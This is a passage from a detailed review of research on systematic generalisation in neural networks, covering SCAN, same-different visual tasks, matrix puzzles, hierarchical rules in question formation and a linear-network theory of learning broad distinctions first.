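| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

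On the random split, one network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands, about 840, got roughly 93 per cent of the rest right. But a network that had learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" could not carry out "jump twice".

The network did much better on "turn left" because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so training included examples of it in longer sequences. JUMP occurred in training only as the whole answer to "jump". This resembles the problem with the unheard syllable "wo", because training never rewarded the network for producing JUMP in a longer sequence. The network's representation of "jump" was also unlike those of the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and the command closest to it scored 0.15.

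Lake and Baroni acknowledged that seeing "jump" only on its own may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. They added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3 per cent with eight added, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. The network could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas a learner with the rule "*x* twice means do *x*, then do *x* again" would have needed no extra examples.

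High scores could also be misleading. In one "turn left" run, all 45 errors were on commands that combined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" with another command. The network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine anyone who understood the words getting the first command right and the second wrong.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tried a fairer version, in which the network had seen every word in many contexts during training and only had to combine them in new ways, as in "jump around right". According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this produced considerably more evidence of generalisation, but the networks still had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent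 ones on SCAN, though their errors were also unsystematic.

### People on a similar task

The claim that people find this easy had rested mostly on thought experiments. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) tested it in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. Each instruction was a string of made-up words, so that participants could not simply rely on the English word "twice", and each answer was a row of coloured circles.

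Four of the words stood for one colour each. If "dax" was red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, then the other three words worked like this:

- "dax fep" gives red, red, red ("fep" repeats the word before it three times)
- "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green ("blicket" alternates its two neighbours)
- "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red ("kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it)

Participants saw 14 instructions with their answers: the four colour words, two demonstrations of each function and four combinations. The colour word "zup" appeared only by itself in these examples, as "jump" had in SCAN, but was in every test instruction. The examples stayed on the screen, so memory did not limit performance.

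People correctly answered 84.3 per cent of the test instructions that used a single function and 76.0 per cent of those that combined functions. These figures exclude participants who failed attention checks or could not reproduce the examples. With everyone included, the overall score was 72.0 per cent. Recurrent networks went through the same 14 examples about 700 times, and no design averaged more than 2.5 per cent.

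This is a large gap, but the adults had used language all their lives, while the networks began with random weights. The participants' mistakes show some of the assumptions they brought to the task. About a quarter of all errors treated each word as standing for exactly one circle, and many errors with "kiki" kept the colours in the same order as the words. In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues told people that "dax" was red and asked what "zup" was, with only red and blue circles available. The example didn't determine the answer, yet 18 of 22 people chose a single blue circle. Such inductive biases help when the language has the expected structure and cause errors when it doesn't.

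Networks later closed the gap in two ways. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports that a network designed for putting new words into known patterns beat people's score of 82.8 per cent on that part of the task. Later, a network matched people after meta-learning on many small invented languages, the approach Lake presents in *Human-like compositional generalization through meta-learning*. The original failure therefore reflects what the first networks lacked at the start, which either a designer or earlier training can supply.

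### What raised the SCAN scores

The length split turned out to mix two difficulties, one of which was stopping the output at the right point. Lake and Baroni had found that their best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent when they gave it the number of actions to produce.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, traced this problem in transformers to the way they encode position. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets each item in a sequence draw directly on every other item, so it needs separate information about order. The standard scheme numbered positions from the start, and the network learned to stop where its training sequences had ended. Csordás and colleagues encoded the distance between items instead. They also raised the limit on training sequences from 22 actions to 26, because the original limit excluded some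 combinations of words from training altogether. With the new limit, encoding distance raised the accuracy of a transformer that applies the same weights in every layer from 21 per cent to 100 per cent.

At the original limit, however, the improved network reached only 20 per cent. About 80 per cent of the test commands there contain combinations missing from training, so the network had probably solved the length problem but not the problem of new combinations.

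Csordás and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers decided when to end training. Researchers usually stop once accuracy on randomly held-out cases no longer improves, but nearly every reasonable network scores close to 100 per cent on those cases long before it has finished improving on the systematic test. On COGS, another dataset, which requires networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas, the published transformer had scored 35 per cent on the systematic test. When they ran the original program without early stopping, the score rose to 65 per cent, and with their other changes it reached 81 per cent. Routine training settings therefore caused some of the reported failures of transformers.

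Large language models improved through prompting, which changes only the text they receive. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) cites two results for the same version of GPT-3 on a systematic SCAN split, 16.7 per cent with a standard prompt and 99.7 per cent with newer methods. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method whose prompt has eight examples of breaking a long command into short ones and 14 examples of translating commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in that order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

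The weights were the same in both conditions, so the low score with the standard prompt understated what the model could do. And 22 examples is very few compared with the more than 16,000 commands in the usual training set. But GPT-3 had already learned what "twice" means in pretraining, its initial, broad training on large amounts of text. The researchers also showed it how to break a command into parts, which is much of what Lake and Baroni had wanted networks to discover.

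### Same or different

A second group of tests used pictures instead of language, and the task was to judge whether two things in a picture are the same. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, first trained nine convolutional networks on each of 23 existing puzzles, which sort line drawings into two classes by an abstract rule. The networks did consistently worse when the rule concerned sameness than when it concerned position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies in the middle. In the hardest puzzle, the rule was that one shape mirrors the other. People in an earlier study found this rule after about six examples, but the best network was still near chance after a million.

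The drawings differed between puzzles, so something other than the rule might have made some of them harder. Ricci and colleagues therefore made pictures with two small black-and-white patterns and labelled the same pictures for two tasks. The first was to say whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically, and the second was to say whether they were identical. The network learned the first task almost immediately in every run. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, over half the runs on the second task never got above chance in 20 million training images.

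Making the patterns themselves larger had little effect, although it greatly increases the number of possible patterns. This suggested to Ricci and colleagues that the network was not memorising patterns, and they proposed that it learned templates that subtract one region of the picture from another to detect any difference. Each template works for only one arrangement of the two patterns, and a larger picture allows many more arrangements. *SpatialSim* describes a related finding by the same team, that the task became easier when the network received each shape separately. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in picking out two objects and comparing them wherever they are.

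*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that other researchers cited this work for the broader claim that networks without feedback connections cannot learn same-different relations at all. That claim was too strong, because by 2019 larger networks pretrained on ImageNet exceeded 95 per cent on four of the sameness puzzles, though with 400,000 training images, as *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports.

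It was still unclear whether those networks had learned sameness in general or only for one kind of drawing. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers found that accuracy dropped sharply when the test images looked very different from the training images. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that this led to the conclusion that such networks could hardly learn the relation in a general form, but its own meta-learning results contradict that conclusion.

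### Corners instead of counting

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* extended the comparison to two more relations. It tested AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and the deeper ResNet-50. Both networks had learned to classify photographs before training on the new tasks.

For same-different judgements, the training images used 20 irregular outlines in varying sizes and positions. AlexNet reached 82 per cent on new images of those outlines, but only 58 per cent on new outlines of the same type and 50 per cent on rectangles, where it always answered "same". ResNet-50 never got far above chance. Twenty shapes allow only 210 pairings, few enough for a network to learn each one instead of a general rule. However, six students who saw 150 of the same images reached about 90 per cent and did not do significantly worse on the new shapes.

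The second task was to judge whether a red dot lay inside or outside a closed outline, among fragments of other outlines. ResNet-50 got 99.8 per cent right on images like those in training. Its accuracy fell to 60 per cent when the outlines were larger, whereas people's accuracy hardly changed.

In the third task, each picture showed two polygons, one containing a red dot, and the correct answer depended on whether the polygon with the dot had more sides than the other. Trained on polygons with three, four or five sides, AlexNet reached 99.7 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 100. With polygons of six, eight and ten sides, both fell to 50 per cent, which is chance.

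The networks probably learned a shortcut. With only three kinds of polygon, a network doesn't have to compare numbers of sides. A dot near a corner of 108 degrees must be in a pentagon, so the answer is "more". A dot near a corner of 60 degrees must be in a triangle, so the answer is "fewer". If the dot is in a square, the network must also look at the other polygon, but a few more rules about corners cover that case. These rules work for every training picture but don't help with octagons. The experiment showed that the networks had not learned "more sides", but it did not establish that they used corners. One of the twelve human participants also had high accuracy in training and generalised little afterwards, but most of the others generalised well.

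### Pretraining on pictures with captions

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied the network's design, its pretraining and the pictures it was trained on. They made same-different tasks from four kinds of object: squiggly outlines, handwritten characters from Omniglot, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each training set had 6,400 pictures with 1,200 different objects.

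Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance on the squiggles, as in the earlier studies. The best results came from a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and can compare any two of them from its first layer. It had been pretrained with a method called CLIP to match 400 million images with their captions. The table shows its accuracy on new objects of all four kinds (columns) after further training on one kind (rows). Guessing would give 50 per cent.

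| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

After training on squiggles, the model recognised sameness in all the other images, but training on the other images did not enable it to recognise sameness in squiggles. Photographs and coloured shapes offer a shortcut, since two objects with the same colour and texture are nearly always the same object. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so the model had to compare their shapes. A further test confirmed that the model used the shortcut. After training on coloured shapes, it classified two objects as "same" 89 per cent of the time when they shared colour and texture but differed in shape. After training on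 plain grey versions, it did so 2 per cent of the time.

In those pictures, "same" objects were identical pixel for pixel, so the models might only have been matching small patches. Tartaglini and colleagues then tried realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, with different lighting and angles. Without any training on such scenes, the pretrained transformers got 80 to 90 per cent right. Researchers later traced how transformers of this kind compare whole objects in their early layers.

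These results refute the general claim that standard deep networks cannot learn an abstract same-different relation. Pretraining made the largest difference, but the architecture mattered too. After training on squiggles, a convolutional network with CLIP pretraining averaged 84 per cent on the other three kinds of object, compared with 98 for the transformer. The convolutional network also did not generalise reliably to the realistic scenes. One of the transformer's five training runs did much worse than the rest. Nobody knows which part of the pretraining helped. It may have been the number of images, their variety, or captions with phrases such as "two of". The networks also learned inefficiently compared with infants under a year old, who can generalise the relation from fewer than ten examples.

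### Matrix puzzles

The third group of tests came from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from 1936. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from usually eight options. The rule might be that the number of shapes grows along each row, or that the third picture in a row contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two, a relation called XOR.

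Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) noted in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that people who practise for a test of abstract reasoning can learn tricks that "shortcut the need for generally-applicable reasoning", and that a network with a large memory is even more likely to do so. The researchers therefore generated their own puzzles, called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million for training in each split. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a type of object and a property, such as "progression, shape, colour". The researchers could control exactly what was new in the test by withholding particular parts or combinations from training.

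Standard convolutional networks did poorly even on puzzles like those in training, with 42.0 per cent for the best of them. Barrett and colleagues then designed a network with a built-in layer for relations. It puts one candidate answer *k* into the empty space, compares every pair of the nine pictures, adds up the results and computes a score:

sₖ = f( Σ g(y, z) )

Here *y* and *z* are the representations of two pictures, and *g* and *f* are small networks. Because the same *g* handles every pair, whatever it learns about one pair applies to all of them. The network picks the candidate with the highest score; a random pick would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. In a second version, the network also had to name the relations, objects and properties in the puzzle.

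| Split | What is new in the test | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the individual puzzles | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | Colours or sizes in between the trained ones | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Held-out pairs | Two familiar rules that never occurred together | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Held-out rules | A relation applied to a property in a new way | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5% | 13.0% |
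| Extrapolation | Colours or sizes from the untrained upper half of the range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Some splits may be harder than others for reasons unrelated to novelty, so it is better to compare scores on familiar and new puzzles within the same split. In the extrapolation split, the answers-only network scored 69.3 per cent on puzzles like those in training and 17.2 on the new ones. In the interpolation split, the drop was from 79.0 to 64.4. Explanations helped the network to recombine rules it knew, but did not improve extrapolation. The interpolation and extrapolation puzzles follow the same rules, so Barrett and colleagues suspected that the network's problem was in perceiving values outside its experience rather than in reasoning. That would not explain the result for shape colour. The network had learned to apply relations to the colour of lines, and a person would almost certainly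 apply them to the colour of shapes too.

They gave no formal human score. In informal trials, experienced participants could score over 80 per cent, while those without preparation often failed to answer all the questions.

### The answer without the question

RAVEN, a smaller set of puzzles in the same style, seemed to show much faster progress. People scored 84.4 per cent on it, and a network called CoPINet soon reached 91.4 per cent. Researchers then tried a version of CoPINet that received only the eight possible answers, without the puzzle. That version scored 94.2 per cent, according to the survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022).

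The fault was in the wrong answers, because the right answer tended to have the properties that were most common among the eight choices. For example, if the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong answers might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of these pictures are large, black or triangular, so choosing the most common size, colour and shape gives the right answer. When other researchers generated fairer wrong answers in a corrected dataset, I-RAVEN, the version that was not given the puzzle fell to 14.2 per cent, close to chance, and the full CoPINet fell to 46.1 per cent.

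RAVEN, then, had a flaw that made networks look better than they were. PGM has a milder form of it: a network given only the answer choices scored 22.4 per cent. Running such a "blind" network is an easy way to check any multiple-choice test for this flaw.

Designs with more built-in structure did well even on the corrected puzzles. One divides its representation of the pictures into groups and applies the same small network to each. It reached 95.0 per cent on I-RAVEN, and 96.8 with a different training method. The architecture of the earlier networks therefore limited them, at least with 42,000 training puzzles. Building in the fact that rules run along rows and columns also helped several designs, but this is again knowledge that people supplied.

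Such layers did not solve extrapolation. In the results that Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected up to early 2022, the best network on PGM's neutral split, where the test puzzles come from the same distribution as the training puzzles, scored 98.0 per cent on that split and 14.9 per cent on the extrapolation split. The highest extrapolation score from any method was 24.9 per cent. Only nine of the 32 methods they compared had results for all eight splits, and nearly half had been evaluated only on the neutral one.

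## Whether networks infer the tree structure of sentences, 2018 to 2026

When a network failed on new matrix puzzles, researchers could rarely tell which rule it had learned instead. Grammar allows a clearer test, because linguists can identify two rules that fit the same training sentences and then check which one a network follows on sentences where the rules conflict.

Sentences have a hierarchical structure, which linguists draw as a tree. Words form phrases, and phrases form clauses and whole sentences. "My walrus that will eat can giggle" has two auxiliary verbs, "will" and "can". To turn it into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary, "can", to the front. They need to know how the sentence divides into clauses to find it. A simpler rule would be to move whichever auxiliary comes first.

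| Statement | Tree rule | Word-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus can giggle | Can my walrus giggle? | Can my walrus giggle? |
| My walrus can see the yak that will eat | Can my walrus see the yak that will eat? | Can my walrus see the yak that will eat? |
| My walrus that will eat can giggle | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? |

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children may never hear questions of the third kind, yet all of them learn the tree rule. He concluded that people are born with a constraint that rules out word-order rules. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Critics have replied that children do hear such questions, or that other features of language point to the tree rule. Standard networks have no such inborn constraint, so researchers can use them to see what a learner without one does with the same evidence.

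### The first experiments

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, generated 120,000 training sentences from a miniature English of 66 words. As in SCAN, one recurrent network read each sentence and another produced the output. A marker at the end of the sentence showed whether to copy it or turn it into a question. During training, the networks copied sentences of the third kind, and so saw their form, but never turned them into questions.

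McCoy and colleagues compared the simple recurrent network with two later designs, the GRU and the LSTM, which have gates that control what they remember. They tested each with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the writing network look back at every step of the reading. They trained each of the six resulting designs from 100 random starts on each of two versions of the language, for a total of 1,200 networks.

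Even the best design got only about 13 per cent of the withheld questions entirely right, and many of the errors were slips such as repeated words. The researchers therefore scored only the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved. Only one design, the GRU with attention, strongly favoured the main clause's auxiliary. Most LSTMs nearly always moved the first auxiliary, although one LSTM with attention followed the tree rule almost perfectly. All six designs chose the main clause's auxiliary more often when auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), which gave the networks another clue to the tree.

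A simple classifier could identify the main auxiliary from the LSTMs' internal representation of a sentence, yet most of the LSTMs moved the other auxiliary.

A network might pick the right auxiliary for reasons specific to questions, so *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) added a second task, changing past tense to present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that uses the nearest noun will write "swim". The table shows how often the median network of 100 random starts followed the tree rule when the two rules conflicted.

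| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by content | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, three versions | 1–5% | 0–4% |
| LSTM designed to form its own trees | 5% | 5% |
| Network built around the correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Two ordinary designs favoured the tree rule for questions but not for tense, so neither had a general preference for trees. Results also varied widely among networks of the same design. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17 to 90 per cent on questions, though they differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples.

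The network in the last row combined words into phrases, and phrases into sentences, by following a grammatical analysis that the researchers supplied. It scored only 5 and 7 per cent when they gave it the same wrong tree shape for every sentence. Marking the correct phrases with brackets in the input of an ordinary GRU did not produce a preference for trees either. The tree-based network could still learn a word-order rule, and it moved the first auxiliary every time when its training examples clearly supported doing so. Its inductive bias towards trees therefore depended on the researchers supplying the correct trees.

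McCoy and colleagues also tested whether networks that learned a tree-based rule for one task would then favour one for the other, and found little transfer. They trained GRUs on both tasks, with examples that settled the rule for one and left the other ambiguous. The median score on the ambiguous task rose only from 1 to 9 per cent for questions and from 4 to 17 per cent for tense. In one variant the tense score reached 99 per cent, but the question data happened to contain the agreement patterns that the tense test required.

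*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers, too, strongly tended to learn word-order rules when trained from scratch. It attributed transformers' success on other grammar tests mainly to massive training sets.

### Pretraining on ordinary text

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave the question test to four transformers pretrained on large collections of text. They trained each one further on 100,000 examples, about half copying and half ambiguous questions. On questions where the rules give different answers, T5 moved the correct auxiliary 87 per cent of the time and BART 96 per cent. Their multilingual versions did so 99 per cent of the time for mT5 and 59 per cent for mBART. Small networks trained from scratch did so 7 to 11 per cent of the time.

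The pretrained models were also much larger, so the researchers reset their weights to random values and retrained them. None of these versions exceeded 50 per cent on the English questions. The preference for trees therefore came from pretraining and not from the architecture alone.

Mueller and colleagues then checked whether the models' training text contained the answer. In 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text, they found 13 adjacent pairs of a statement and its matching question with two auxiliaries, and all 13 fitted both rules. They estimated that mT5 was trained on about two pairs that distinguished the rules, in some 57 billion tokens of English (a token is a word or part of a word). But this count covers only questions beside their matching statement. A question such as "Can the people who have paid leave?" is evidence for the tree rule by itself, and the training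 text probably included questions with that structure.

The rule also carried over from English to German. After learning to form questions only in English, mT5 almost always moved the right auxiliary in German, although it usually left a copy in the original position. On passive sentences it moved the right noun but otherwise followed the English steps where German requires different ones, so its output was ungrammatical. The procedure it had learned in English and transferred to German used the tree structure of sentences.

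### Longer training and a different objective

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on McCoy's two tasks, with 100,000 examples each. They continued for 300,000 updates, long after the networks had mastered sentences like those in training. Generalisation that arrives this late is called "grokking". If training had stopped at the usual point, average accuracy would have been below 40 per cent on the withheld questions and below 50 per cent on tense. By the end, it was between 80 and 90 per cent on questions and nearly 80 per cent on tense.

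Most networks of intermediate depth eventually learned the tree rule, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too soon and to using networks with too few or too many layers. Csordás and colleagues had also blamed stopping too soon for failures on other tests.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed another difference. Earlier studies had trained networks only to produce the answer, whereas Murty and colleagues had trained theirs to predict every word, including those of the original statement. For a statement and its question written as one sequence *s*, the error in this second method, called language modelling, is

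−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

One example sequence contains the sentence "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a marker indicating that a question should follow, and the question itself. The sequence has 21 items, including punctuation. Language modelling adds up the error over all 21, while the earlier method counted only the error on items 12 to 21, which make up the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks, with five random starts each. Only language modelling produced high scores on all five tasks. It averaged about 75 per cent on English questions, and some runs reached 100. A GRU also learned the tree rule for questions under language modelling but not under the older objective, so the effect does not depend on the transformer design. The most informative comparison was with the same kind of transformer trained without counting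 its errors in predicting the statement. This version's best average on English questions, across many settings, was 60 per cent. With suitable settings, it matched language modelling on German questions and English passives, so predicting the whole sequence helps but isn't always necessary.

One likely reason is that predicting a statement takes more grammar than copying it. After "my walruses that the newt does confuse", a network must link the verb to "walruses" to predict "do" rather than "does". A network that has already read the whole statement can just copy the word. This can't be the full explanation, because language modelling also favoured the tree rule on a simple agreement task in which no training sentence distinguished between the rules.

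A low score did not mean that a network lacked the tree rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a half-trained network that followed it on 30 per cent of withheld questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a transformer draws on. One selection of heads followed the tree rule every time, and another never did. Both usually remained available for the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the tree rule fits, they could no longer find a part that followed word order. (Researchers have since tried to predict a network's choice from its attention heads, as in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).)

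### Learning from what children hear

These small networks were trained on one or two constructions in a tiny artificial language. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) instead trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in real speech addressed to North American children. They used 9.6 million words, which is near the low end of what American children hear by the age of three, and trained each type of network ten times from different random starting weights. The networks did well on many other points of grammar.

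For questions, the networks ranked six versions formed from the same statement. The versions differed in which auxiliary was moved to the front and which was deleted from its original place. Two of the six followed rules based only on the sentence's tree structure. The LSTMs preferred one of these two 26 per cent of the time and the transformers 27 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected by chance. The networks most often preferred the version that moved the first auxiliary and deleted the main one.

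The researchers also trained networks on 10,870 statements and questions from the same recordings. These networks picked the right first word almost every time for ordinary questions, but followed the word-order rule more often than the tree rule when the two conflicted. With some pairs of auxiliaries, however, they usually moved the same one regardless of its position. Training the networks first to predict the next word in all the recordings made LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the tree rule and transformers less likely.

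More text of this kind has not helped with questions. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on up to 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles and simple writing. The test was to pick a correct question over one with the wrong auxiliary in front, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
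|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-like, without questions that separate the rules | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | – |
| Child-like, with such questions at their natural rate | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Wikipedia | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

Leaving out the questions that distinguish between the rules, about 0.2 per cent of sentences, made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues describe the child-like text as better than Wikipedia for learning questions, but the accuracies they report are higher for Wikipedia. Accuracy on other parts of grammar did improve with more text. For example, accuracy in choosing between "himself" and "herself" rose from about 53 per cent at 10 million words to 73 per cent at 100 million. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 79 per cent on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every type of sentence in the test. Current language models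 clearly handle these questions, so the remaining dispute is about how much text a learner needs.

Children improve quickly on this construction. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children between about three and four and a half got 38 per cent of such questions right, and older children, up to nearly six, got 80 per cent. The children had to produce the questions themselves, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores on a test that offers a choice between two sentences.

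Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether evidence of tree structure in one language helps a network learn it in another. They trained small transformers on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in a first language and then on 50 million in English, after removing the English sentences that reveal the tree rule for agreement. When they removed such sentences from the first language too, accuracy on the main English test was 51 to 56 per cent, again close to guessing. Keeping those sentences in the first language raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

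When both languages were English, the gain was 5.5 points. It shrank to 0.8 when the researchers gave every word in the second round a new code, which kept the grammar the same but made the vocabulary entirely new. Keeping 1,000 shared codes restored the gain, so the transfer depended on some familiar vocabulary. But the researchers had frozen most of the network during the second round, and a network that could keep adjusting might transfer more.

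### Two readings, and what they predict for a child's input

On one reading, ordinary networks have no preference for trees and learn tree-based rules only when the training data favour such rules. McCoy and colleagues leaned towards this view in 2020, as did Yedetore and colleagues. If it is correct, a network trained on about as much text as a child receives in speech will follow word order or individual words, or guess, and more text of the same kind will help little. A learner with suitable trees built in should do much better.

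The other reading is that the preference for the tree rule emerges with enough data, enough training or the right objective. The work on pretraining, late generalisation and language modelling supports this reading. This reading predicts that a network given a child's input can find the tree rule with enough training on it, or at least that the network's accuracy will rise with more text.

For questions, the results on child-sized text fit the first reading better. Training to predict every word was not enough on its own for the networks of Yedetore and colleagues or of Yang and colleagues, and accuracy did not rise between 10 and 100 million words. Small transformers did come to prefer trees from ambiguous examples, however, so the strong claim that ordinary networks can't is wrong. Building in trees has not been enough either. When Yang and colleagues used grammatical analyses to guide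 a transformer's attention, it gained only a modest advantage on questions at 10 million words.

The main gap in this evidence is that it does not show what longer training would do. Yang and colleagues ended training soon after performance on held-out text stopped improving, and the same practice had hidden late generalisation in the artificial language. A network's failure on text does not show that children are born with a preference for tree structure either. Children also hear the rhythm and melody of speech, see what people are talking about and usually know what a question is meant to find out, and any of these could help them work out which words belong together.

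## The mathematics of learning hierarchical structure, 2013 to 2026

The grammar experiments show what particular networks learned from particular sentences. Predicting what a network will learn, and from how much data, requires a theory. Researchers have developed two for hierarchical structure. One predicts how long a network takes to learn each distinction in a set of nested categories. The other predicts how many examples a network needs to learn the rules of an artificial grammar. Both give definite answers by simplifying the network or the data.

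### Broad distinctions first

Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Networks that learn facts about living things do the same. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explained this order with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It continued work the three had begun in 2013.

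The network has an input unit for each item, an output unit for each property and a layer of units in between. Unlike the units in Hinton's family-tree network, these do not squash their totals, which makes the network linear. For an input *x* and two layers of weights W₁ and W₂, its answer is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Depth changes how a linear network learns but not what it can compute, because a single layer with the weights W₂W₁ would give the same outputs. In the table below, adapted from an example by Saxe and colleagues, a 1 means the item has the property.

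| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Learning in this network depends on the correlations between items and properties, which here are just the entries of the table. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns, or modes. Each mode *k* assigns a number *vₖ* to every item and a number *uₖ* to every property, and has an overall strength *σₖ*, its singular value. For property *p* and item *i*,

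entry(p, i) = Σₖ σₖ · uₖ(p) · vₖ(i)

This table has four modes. One covers what all the items share. Another gives the animals positive numbers and the plants negative ones, and the remaining two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

The singular value of the animal–plant mode can be found by adding the two animal columns and subtracting the two plant columns. This gives 0 for "grows", 2 for "moves", −2 for "has roots", and 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the other properties. Their squares add up to 12. Dividing by the four items involved gives 3, so the singular value is √3, about 1.73. The canary and the salmon differ only in flying and swimming, and the same steps give their mode a singular value of 1. The animal–plant mode has a larger singular value because more items and properties vary with it.

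### Why strong modes are faster

The network starts with very small random weights, so its own strength for each mode, *a*, starts near zero and has to grow to σ. This strength is the product of one weight in each layer, and training changes each of the two in proportion to the other. Growth therefore depends on how much of the mode the network already has, as well as on the remaining error:

da/dt = (2/τ) · a · (σ − a)

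Here *t* is training time and τ is a constant that sets the pace. If *a₀* is the starting strength, the solution is

a(t) = σ · e^(2σt/τ) / (e^(2σt/τ) − 1 + σ/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve. While *a* is tiny it grows exponentially at the rate 2σ/τ, but from such a low start that little seems to happen. Then it rises quickly and levels off at σ. Going from a small starting strength ε to within ε of the final value takes about

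t = (τ/σ) · ln(σ/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode with twice the singular value takes little more than half as long. In a network with one layer of weights, growth depends only on the remaining error, and the time is τ · ln(σ/ε), which hardly depends on σ. With ε = 0.01, the times for the four-item example, in units of τ, are:

| Mode | Singular value | Two layers of weights | One layer |
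|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

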